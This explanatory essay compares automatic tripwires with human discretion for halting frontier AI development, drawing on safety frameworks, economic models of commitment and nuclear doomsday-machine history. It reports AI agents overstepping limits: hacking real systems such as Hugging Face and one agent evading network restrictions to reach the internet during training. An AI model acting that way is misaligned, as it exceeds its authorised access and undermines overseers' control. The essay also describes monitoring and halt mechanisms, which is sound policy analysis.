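# Automated tripwires versus human discretion in enforcing AI development halts

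## What is an automatic halt to AI development, and what is the alternative?

An automatic halt to AI development stops the training, internal use or release of an AI system when a test or monitor detects a condition set in advance. This condition is called a tripwire. No person decides at that moment whether to stop. The alternative is discretion, in which the people in charge look at the evidence when it arrives and decide whether to stop. Many arrangements combine the two, with a rule determining part of the decision and a person making the rest.

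AI companies have already made promises about halts. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged a pause of this kind in 2023 and removed the pledge in 2026.

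In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each paused some training for weeks after their AI agents took unauthorised actions against real computer systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needed something predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

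### What a halt can stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages. They gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The processing power used is called compute. Post-training refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the others. Along the way, staff run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous. The company may then use the model internally, and may release it. Customers reach most released models through the company's own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

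A halt before pre-training prevents a more capable model from being created. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

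Later halts act on a model that already exists. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. It also describes a halt to internal use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. A halt to release keeps the public away from a model but leaves the weights on the company's servers, where someone might steal them. Karnofsky's example of a commitment therefore forbids a developer even to store a sufficiently dangerous model without strong security. After release, a developer can still switch off the copies it hosts, but nobody can recall open weights.

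Governments might also restrict the training of models but not their use. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a regime in which states prohibit new frontier training and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, but let people keep running existing models on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, which may be prohibitively difficult, according to the paper.

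### The five parts of a halt

Whatever stage it interrupts, a halt has five parts:

- the condition, meaning the state of affairs that should cause a stop, such as a test score above a line;
- the detector, which finds out whether the condition holds, and may be an evaluation team, a monitoring program or an outside inspector;
- the decision to stop;
- the execution, which is the business of ending jobs on the chips, cutting off users or locking up weights;
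- the restart, meaning the terms on which work resumes and who judges whether the developer has met them.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* also breaks a halt into steps. It proposes that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Other developers should pause similar work when they learn of the failure. Someone should then investigate and reduce the danger, and work should resume when the model meets safety thresholds. These steps cover a whole industry, while the five parts above also apply to a single halt by a single company and separate deciding to stop from actually stopping.

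A rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 illustrates most of the parts of a halt. The condition is a likely violation of a critical security boundary by a model in training or testing. The detector is automated. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. An alert then pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nolan's article described this as a tool that triggers "an automatic pause". In an earlier article by Fortune (2026) and in OpenAI's own text, the teams do the pausing. The accounts therefore differ on whether the tool or the teams pause the activity, which is the part of the halt that is in dispute.

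Engineers have long considered automation one function at a time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that a machine can perform: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In aviation, a ground-proximity warning detects danger but leaves the response to the pilot, whereas *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) notes that newer automatic collision avoidance takes control if the pilot does not. A halt adds the steps of writing the condition that triggers it and deciding afterwards whether to restart. These steps can be automated too. For example, a timer could lift a halt after 90 days, or a second test could.

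Halts can be automatic to different degrees, and a halt that is automatic in one part may fail in another. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached the public internet. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The company decided against a restart, announcing that it would never resume training that model.

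OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for executing a halt. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is fail-closed, meaning that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Ordinarily, the decision to intervene still comes from outside the system.

### A scale of five steps

The decision to halt and the power to undo it affect whether others will believe a promise to halt more than any other part of the process. Halts fall into five levels, based on how much freedom people keep to make or undo that decision.

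| Step | What happens when the tripwire fires | Who can prevent or lift the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free judgement | Leaders learn of the result and consider it | There is no halt unless they choose one |
| 2. Guideline | A published policy recommends a halt | Leaders, who may depart from the policy |
| 3. Halt by default | Work stops unless someone objects in time | A named person, by override |
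| 4. Self-executing, reversible | Work stops at once | A person or body, but only afterwards |
| 5. Self-executing, irreversible | Work stops at once | Nobody |

Amodei leaves the decision to halt to human judgement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a general stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely, but adds, without specifying a test or threshold, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

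Safety frameworks mostly sit at the second step or lean towards the third, depending on small differences in wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve of them. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" at critical capability levels, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. No company scored above 50 per cent for having a policy to stop work until controls are good enough, and eight of the twelve scored 25 per cent or less.

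OpenAI's 30-minute rule belongs at the third step, because a pause follows unless staff can show that the alert is false. It is a weak example because staff still have to carry out the pause. The fourth step exists at a small scale. Nolan reports that Anthropic has a system that blocks any apparent attempt by a model to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. *The Moral Check* (2026) would extend the idea to whole models. It assigns a model the value G = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₖ, where each I is 1 if the model has stayed within one hazard threshold and 0 if it has breached it. A single breach makes G zero, and the model's credential for deployment lapses. This is meant to take the most serious deployment decisions away from human overseers whose judgement the paper describes as compromised.

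Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a similar scale in 1978, with ten levels running from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At one level in between, the human has "a restricted time to veto". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such scales make automation and human control look like opposites, when good design can provide plenty of both. He also warns against too much of either. Boeing's designers were so sure of an automatic system on the 737 MAX that they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. His objection is fair for machines in general, but the scale here ranks only the freedom not to halt, so a developer at the first step may still have excellent automatic monitoring.

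### One case at each step

Suppose that a developer is three weeks from releasing a model and its evaluators test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The tripwire follows Karnofsky's example: the model can advise a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give that person more than a 10 per cent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can try this directly. The evaluators instead set novices laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without. The helped group does far better, and the result crosses the line. (The model has passed the test in the sense of showing the ability. Alaga and Schuett would say that it failed.)

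Under free judgement, the result goes to the chief executive. A rival is about to launch, some engineers think the tasks were too easy, and the safety team wants to stop. If the chief executive carries on, the company has broken no promise. A guideline constrains the chief executive slightly more. The published framework recommends a pause at this result, so carrying on means giving the board and the press an awkward explanation, which the chief executive may decide is worth it.

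With a halt by default, training stops at six that evening unless the head of safety signs an override and records the reasons. There could be good reasons for an override. Karnofsky points out, for example, that a model may do well on a test only because it has memorised similar tasks. But if the managers still disagree at six, training stops, whereas under the guideline it would have continued.

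At the fourth step, the evaluation software passes the result straight to the system that assigns work to the chips, which ends the run and locks the weights. The head of safety hears about it afterwards. If a second test shows that the first was wrong, the board can restart the run, and the company has lost a few days. At the fifth step, the same signal destroys the only keys to the encrypted weights. If the test was wrong, the company loses the whole model, but no investor or minister can pressure anyone into unlocking it.

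The five arrangements differ much less if the test misses the danger, perhaps because the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability. Automating the decision to halt does not improve the test, so when the test misses a danger, no tripwire fires and any halt depends on someone acting on a suspicion.

### Who makes the promise, and who has to believe it

In the simplest case, a company binds itself. An industry could also bind its members, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, though competition law is an obstacle. According to an article in Lawfare, a US court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is illegal whatever its purpose, and the risk depends on how much commitment members must make.

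A state can set binding rules for companies under its jurisdiction. Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 differed on who should decide when to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. One would let the Homeland Security secretary order it, and the other would leave the decision to the companies. Both rely on somebody's discretion. Governments might also control the chips directly, by requiring hardware that stops working when it loses authorization. A state can also make promises to other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers guarantees by the United States that its AI systems will not help it violate the rights of others, and finds that a system that honours the guarantee might still help build a successor that does not.

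Different audiences want different things from these promises. Rivals want to know that they will not stop alone, which is why Karnofsky allows early commitments an escape clause for when a developer outside the commitment is about to take the lead. Governments have to judge whether voluntary promises make legislation unnecessary. The public mostly has to rely on what companies disclose. Employees are an audience too, and more than 1,100 of them at four leading developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. They can also see what outsiders cannot, such as whether a training run really stopped, so a promise that satisfies a company's own engineers may do little for a competitor or a foreign government.

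### Two opposed worries

Can any of these audiences believe a promise to halt if whoever made it can still decide when the time comes? One worry is that people will not stop when they should. Amodei calls his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars. A chief executive in that position has a strong incentive to doubt a test result that calls for a halt. The opposite worry is that a rule will stop people when it should not, because the test was wrong or circumstances have changed since the rule was written.

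Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, which they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks useless or harmful measures, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Test results do not always help. In 2025, several companies tested whether new models could help novices develop biological weapons and could not rule it out. They released the models with extra safeguards. A person can weigh an uncertain result when it arises, but whoever writes an automatic rule must decide in advance whether such a result triggers a halt.

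## Why might a promise to halt not be believed?

A developer can sincerely promise to halt and still have good reasons to continue when the alarm comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is not the best one to follow later. Anyone who can foresee this has reason to doubt the promise.

### The plan to announce and the plan to follow

The idea comes from economic policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that chooses the best policy at each moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. This can happen even when society agrees on its goals and the government knows what its actions will do.

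One of their examples is a flood plain on which, for society's sake, nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people know this in advance. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent this, but people would not believe an announcement that there will be no dams.

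Their main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment u depends on the gap between the inflation people expect, xᵉ, and the inflation they get, x:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Once people have set wages and prices expecting no inflation, a government can create jobs by causing a burst of inflation. People foresee this and expect inflation from the start, so the country gets high inflation and unemployment stays at u*. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

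Both examples have the same structure. The government's later policy, π₂, affects an earlier decision by the public, x₁, because people anticipate it. But x₁ is in the past when the government chooses π₂, so the government ignores π₂'s effect on it. Choosing step by step gives the best overall result only if π₂ has no effect on x₁ or x₁ does not affect welfare. The problem arises even though the government considers the whole future every time it chooses. Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948 on the grounds that policymakers know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects, but Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to policymakers who know both. Better AI tests would therefore not by themselves make a promise to halt believable.

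Suppose a developer announces in January that it will halt if tests show that its next model can help someone make a biological weapon. If others believe this, rivals may slow down too, legislators may leave the matter to the company, and researchers who care about safety may come to work there. In September the tests show that the model can help, and a rival is a few weeks behind. The developer already has whatever benefits the promise could bring. Halting now would give the rival the lead and could not change anything the rival did between January and September. The developer therefore has reason to continue, perhaps by claiming that the test was faulty. If rivals foresaw this in January, they would not have believed the promise or slowed down because of it.

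The government in the flood-plain example wants what is best for everyone and still can't make people believe its promise. A developer has the same problem and a second one, which is that it bears only part of the harm its model might do, so it may prefer to continue even when nobody's expectations are at stake. Removing the second problem would not remove the first, because a company run entirely for the public good might still break its promise in September if its leaders thought a less careful rival would otherwise win.

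The companies' own policies allow this change of plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI's framework made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and that Anthropic's gave the final decision to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Such clauses may be sensible when the science is uncertain, but they give outsiders little basis for predicting what those leaders will do.

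### When halting is in a developer's own interest

A company's promise to maintain safety standards can be credible without outside enforcement if the danger threatens the company as well, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that it cannot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two AI firms that can each develop at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens.

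A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If two equally capable firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If they advance only as fast as safety research, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and the firms do at least as well by pacing if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least that large. For example, if racing would raise profits by 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the risk must be at least about 10 per cent a year for pacing to do as well.

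Fudenberg and Koh find that whether firms race or pace depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, the firms race, so something has to bind them to a promise. When risk is high, only pacing is stable, and a promise needs no penalty behind it because neither firm would gain by breaking it. In between, either racing or pacing can last, since each firm does best by matching the other. An announcement might then help just by persuading each firm that the other will pace.

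The low range may include dangers that the public would consider intolerable, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and a disaster that ended two large companies might do far more harm to everyone else. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from defecting.

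### Making it costly to break a promise

A developer with an incentive to break its promise can try to change that incentive. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this remedy to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world. Schelling's answer was that a state can tie its hands by making it impossible, or very damaging to itself, to break its word.

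*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader sinks costs by spending something now, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he or she fails to follow through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is audience costs, the punishment that voters and other domestic audiences inflict on a leader who makes a public commitment and backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands.

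Publishing a safety framework constrains a developer to some extent. Audience costs work only if somebody notices that the developer has broken its promise, objects and can do something about it. Employees are the best placed to notice, and they can resign. Investors may also notice, but they may welcome the breach. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* raises a similar doubt about American voters, who might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

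Spending money on safety is a weaker signal. A developer's decision to hire a large safety team may be evidence of its intentions, but the money is gone whether or not it halts in September, so the expense doesn't affect that choice.

Regulation can supply a penalty that companies could not create for themselves, and they might welcome it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it, each investing in safety. It shows that legal minimums sometimes leave both companies better off and the technology safer, because each can count on the other's investment. Both would then be willing to pay for the regulation. But in some cases where the law set a low standard for the second company, the first cut its own investment, and the technology ended up less safe than with no regulation.

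### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest give the simplest account of how large the penalty must be. They model a state's promise not to exploit an AI advantage against another state, so their account applies to a developer's halt only by analogy.

State A is going to obtain powerful AI and, with it, an overwhelming advantage over State B. A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from using the advantage to attack B's sovereignty, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. B does not know which. The game has three steps:

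1. A promises restraint and attaches a penalty m, which it will pay only if it breaks the promise.
2. B sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If B holds back and A later exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c.
3. If there has been no war, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Keeping the promise gives both sides zero.

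The last step determines the earlier ones. An aggressive A receives V_D − m if it breaks its promise and zero if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty m is at least V_D. If the advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive state, a penalty of 100 is enough but 90 is not. With a large enough penalty, B can safely hold back whichever kind of state it faces.

B still cannot tell from the promise whether A is restrained or aggressive. Suppose that only a restrained state attached the penalty to its promise. B would then attack any state that did not, and an aggressive state would lose 30. If the aggressive state attached the penalty too, it would avoid the war and could then keep the promise for zero or break it for V_D − m. Since zero is better than −30, both kinds of state make the same promise. They act differently only if an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage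 unused that it would rather fight at once. This requires a loss of at least c from leaving the advantage unused, and a penalty of at least V_D + c, or 130 in the example.

Much of the debate about AI companies' promises concerns whether their leaders mean them. A competitor or a government doesn't need to know whether they do if the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough. But if the penalty is too small, an insincere developer can publish the same framework as a sincere one, and readers can't tell them apart by the promise alone.

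Sunk costs fail in this model for a related reason. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it also gets the chance to exploit its advantage later, so it will match whatever a restrained state is willing to spend. Patell and Guest prove that any sunk cost high enough to make an aggressive state give up would also make a restrained state give up.

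### When the gain grows or the leaders change

A penalty that is large enough today may not be large enough when it is needed. Patell and Guest call one reason the power shift problem. Powerful AI would change the position of whoever had it, so a sum that looks enormous now might look trivial to a state whose economy had grown many times over. Foreign disapproval might also matter less to a state that no longer needed other countries. A fixed fine that would deter a developer from training today's model might also be small beside the revenue from a model that could do most office work.

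One response is to make the penalty for breaking the promise grow over time. Patell and Guest consider escrow, in which an outsider holds assets that the state would lose by breaking its word, and suggest that the amount could increase with the economy. AI chips might suit this purpose, since a state could keep them in another country and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. But an aggressive state might take the chips back by force, and few governments would agree to a deposit large enough to matter. Patell and Guest also discuss assets that would lock or degrade automatically after a violation.

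The type shift problem is that whoever makes the promise may change. Governments lose elections, and a leader may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest let p be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it obtains its advantage. If B expects a state that has turned aggressive to break its promise, B's expected loss is pV_B from holding back and c from war, so B holds back only if p is no more than c/V_B. If c is 30 and V_B is 100, war is the better choice for B when the risk that A will turn aggressive is more than 30 per cent.

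This calculation applies only when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive state. If m was already at least V_D, a state would keep the promise even after changing from restrained to aggressive. The change becomes dangerous when new leaders value the advantage more than anyone expected when setting the penalty. A developer can change in this way when its board dismisses the chief executive, when it sells shares to the public or when a government takes control of it. Any of these events could undermine a promise that depends on the good character of its current managers.

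In theory, removing the choice would deal with both problems. Patell and Guest call such an action a foreclosure guarantee. If the promise were impossible to break, nobody would have to compare the penalty with the gain or guess who will be in charge. A halt that takes effect without a human decision comes close to such a guarantee, but it would also take effect when the alarm was false.

### The case for keeping some freedom

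Economists who accepted the argument for rules soon met this difficulty in central banking. A government can convince people that inflation will stay low by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little to protect jobs in a severe recession. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause. The government could dismiss the banker, but would suffer some harm by doing so. In ordinary times the harm would outweigh anything the government could gain, so the banker would have a free hand and people could expect low inflation. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the harm, and the banker, knowing this, would change course to avoid dismissal.

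In Lohmann's scheme, the penalty must be high enough to stop the government from overriding the banker whenever it is tempted, but low enough that the government will still do so when the rule is causing serious damage.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom people should leave themselves when they expect both temptation and new information. They imagine someone who plans to save but knows that, when the time comes, he will value the future at only a fraction β of what he now thinks right. He may also discover a genuine need to spend, and only he will know the strength of that need, θ. If others could observe θ, he could sign a contract that allowed spending in exactly the right cases, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. Similarly, if an outside inspector can establish that an alarm is false, a rule requiring a halt can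 include an exception for that case. Leaving the developer discretion is therefore worthwhile only when it knows something that others cannot check.

With two possible levels of need, low (θ_l) and high (θ_h), the answer depends on whether β is greater than the ratio θ_l/θ_h. If it isn't, the person should leave himself no choice. For example, if the high need makes spending twice as valuable as the low one, the ratio is one half, so someone who will give the future half its proper weight or less should fix his spending in advance. If temptation is weaker, he should keep some choice, and if it is weak enough, he will choose correctly without any restriction.

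When need can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always limits the most tempting choices. Under certain conditions, it simply requires a minimum level of saving and allows complete freedom above that. Without a limit, someone would spend more than even the greatest possible need could justify, so forbidding that extreme rules out no justified spending. The same mathematics applies to a government inclined to overspend, and Halac and Yared later extended it to governments whose economic shocks persist from year to year. It also applies to people whose choices affect others who have no say, which is closer to the developer's position. An equivalent for AI might be to require a minimum set of precautions after any alarm and leave the developer free to do more.

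### A worked example

Amador and colleagues ruled out payments, but using Lohmann's escape clause has a price. To see what this price can add, suppose that a tripwire fires and halting would cost the developer 10. If the alarm is true, continuing causes harm of 50, with 4 falling on the developer and 46 on other people. If the alarm is false, continuing causes no harm. Only the developer can tell whether the alarm is true.

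A developer with discretion never halts. It would lose 10 by halting after any alarm, but only 4 by continuing after a true alarm and nothing by continuing after a false one. Because the developer always continues, discretion can serve as the baseline, with a gain of zero.

A rigid rule halts the work at every alarm, and each halt loses 10. If the alarm is true, the halt also prevents harm of 50, for a net gain of 40. If a share f of alarms is false, the average gain is 40(1 − f) − 10f, or 40 − 50f. The rule therefore beats discretion as long as fewer than 80 per cent of alarms are false, which can be compared with how often real tests are wrong.

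If the developer can override the halt for a price of 8, it will do so after a false alarm to avoid losing 10. After a true alarm, it would lose 12 by overriding (the price of 8 plus its own share of the harm, 4), so it accepts the halt and loses 10. Others can therefore tell from its choice which alarms are false, even though they can't check directly. Any price between 6 and 10 works. Below 6, the developer would override true alarms as well, and above 10 it would override none.

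If half of all alarms are false, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | After a true alarm | After a false alarm | Average gain per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Work continues | Work continues | 0 |
| Rigid rule | Work halts, gain of 40 | Work halts, loss of 10 | 15 |
| Override priced at 8 | Work halts, gain of 40 | Developer pays and continues | 20 |

The payment does not reduce the total gain, because the developer loses 8 and the recipient, perhaps a public fund, gains 8. If the developer lost reputation instead of money, nobody would receive anything, and the average gain would fall to 16, still slightly better than under the rigid rule.

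The override price works like the penalty m in Patell and Guest's model. This developer halts after every alarm only if the penalty for continuing is at least 10. With a penalty of 8, it would continue after some alarms, so it has an escape clause even if no one intended one.

The range of workable prices is narrow, running from the cost of halting minus the developer's own share of the harm up to the full cost of halting. Its width is therefore 4, the harm the developer would bear. If the developer bore none of the harm, it would have the same reason to override true alarms as false ones, and no price could make it halt for true alarms but override false ones.

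Competition can shift the range of workable prices. If a rival catches up and the cost of halting rises to 15, the developer would rather pay 12 and continue after a true alarm, so the price of 8 no longer works. The price would now have to be between 11 and 15, and no single price suits both situations. This weakens the analogy with central banking, because a government's willingness to pay for an override reflects how severe a crisis is, whereas a developer's may reflect only how close a rival is.

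Expectations can make the problem worse. Economists studying fixed exchange rates found that an escape clause can lead to more than one outcome, some far worse than a rate that nobody can change. Something similar could happen with a promise to halt. If rivals expect the developer to halt after a true alarm, they may slow down, which keeps the cost of halting at 10 and makes the price of 8 enough to deter an override. If they expect an override, they may race, which raises the cost of halting to 15 and makes the override worth buying.

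The sorting also fails if the developer cannot tell true alarms from false. If half of alarms are false, it would expect to bear harm of 2 from continuing after any alarm. It would therefore always override at a price below 8 and always halt at a price above 8, which amounts to either discretion or a rigid rule. Partial knowledge may not be enough either. If the developer identifies both true and false alarms correctly 80 per cent of the time, an override priced at 8 brings an average gain of 15, the same as the rigid rule. At 60 per cent the gain is only 10, so relying on the developer's judgement is worse than halting every time.

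## What does the doomsday machine show about giving up control?

Nuclear strategists had to work out how to make promises believable decades before AI developers did. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation wants its enemy to believe the threat, but retaliation can't undo the damage of a nuclear attack. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, wrote that once a president's anger had cooled, "revenge may appear to make less sense" than making the best of a bad situation (quoted in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). A machine that retaliated by itself would remove the president's hesitation, and Kahn used an imaginary one to show the drawbacks of doing that.

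### Kahn's machine

Kahn described the doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined the United States spending about $10 billion on a weapon that could do nothing except kill everyone on Earth. It would lie thousands of feet underground, and a computer linked to it would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country. If the computer detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the device, and nobody could stop it.

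Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six properties, which Wohlstetter lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The machine easily has the first four. An enemy can't destroy it, bargain with it or hope the president will lose his nerve, and its $10 billion cost was a fraction of one year's US military spending. Kahn thought it would also minimize accidents and miscalculations. Its trigger is several explosions, which are harder to mistake than a radar blip, although he mentioned coding errors as an important technical worry.

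The doomsday machine cannot be adequately controlled. If deterrence breaks down, Kahn wrote, the failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with human decision-makers would address the second objection, but Kahn still found the machine unacceptable because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He expected most leaders to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, rather than buy one.

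He also imagined a version for lesser offences, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world at the first violation. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. Each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed.

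### Giving up part of the choice

Thomas Schelling, the economist behind the idea of tying hands, was interested in less drastic ways to give up control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells two of his examples. In one, a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This only works if the other driver sees the wheel being thrown out.

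In the second example, two mountain climbers are roped together and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, since jumping would kill them both. But if that climber moves closer to the edge or lifts one foot off the rock, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and nobody has to decide to carry it out. Governments can create a similar risk by keeping missiles ready to fire at short notice or by letting junior commanders launch them.

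A military tripwire force is a small body of troops in the path of a possible invasion. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but if its soldiers were killed there, a president would find it very hard to stay out of the war. Despite its name, a tripwire force sets off nothing automatically. The president still decides, but has more to lose by doing nothing once soldiers have died. The force therefore resembles the penalty in Patell and Guest's model more than it resembles Kahn's computer.

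### The Soviet dead hand

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, so it deters nobody. About twenty years later, the real Soviet Union put a partly automatic nuclear retaliation system into service and kept it secret. Its designers wanted Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders and cut their communications. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the commander of Russia's missile forces did not publicly confirm until 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

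Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most careful account of how the system would work:

1. In peacetime, the equipment that transmits launch orders is disconnected, so the forces physically can't carry one out.
2. If radars or satellites report an attack, the leaders confer and may send a preliminary command, which connects the equipment. Because this does not launch anything, they can send it on fairly uncertain evidence.
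3. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch, but only under certain conditions. The post must have confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and it must have lost both the political leadership and the General Staff, the highest military command.
4. If the conditions hold, the officers in the reserve post assess the situation and issue the order. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts their number at three.
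5. Special command missiles take off and broadcast the order by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles, bypassing every level of command in between.

The Soviet military rehearsed part of this sequence on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the test from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. In its account, a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command missile at a test site. The missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka, 40 minutes after the first launch.

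Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Podvig says the extent of the officers' freedom is unknown, but he cites Soviet documents from the 1980s which show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a crisis with a warning to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. These documents are better evidence than recollections of how the equipment worked, so a person probably always had the last decision, even in the state that came closest to building Kahn's machine.

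The United States dealt with the same danger by delegating to people. Presidents gave generals and admirals authority to launch nuclear weapons if contact with Washington was lost, an arrangement that Blair traced from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. Blair (2014) attributed the difference to political culture, since Soviet leaders could not accept handing such authority to subordinates and automated instead. A developer that wants to take the decision to halt away from its chief executive can likewise give it to software or to a staff member with standing orders.

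Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who are sure that their forces will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch at the first alarm, and Podvig notes that Soviet procedures allowed them to wait for positive confirmation of an attack. But analysts at RAND list a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main paths to an unintended nuclear war.

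### The proposal for an American version

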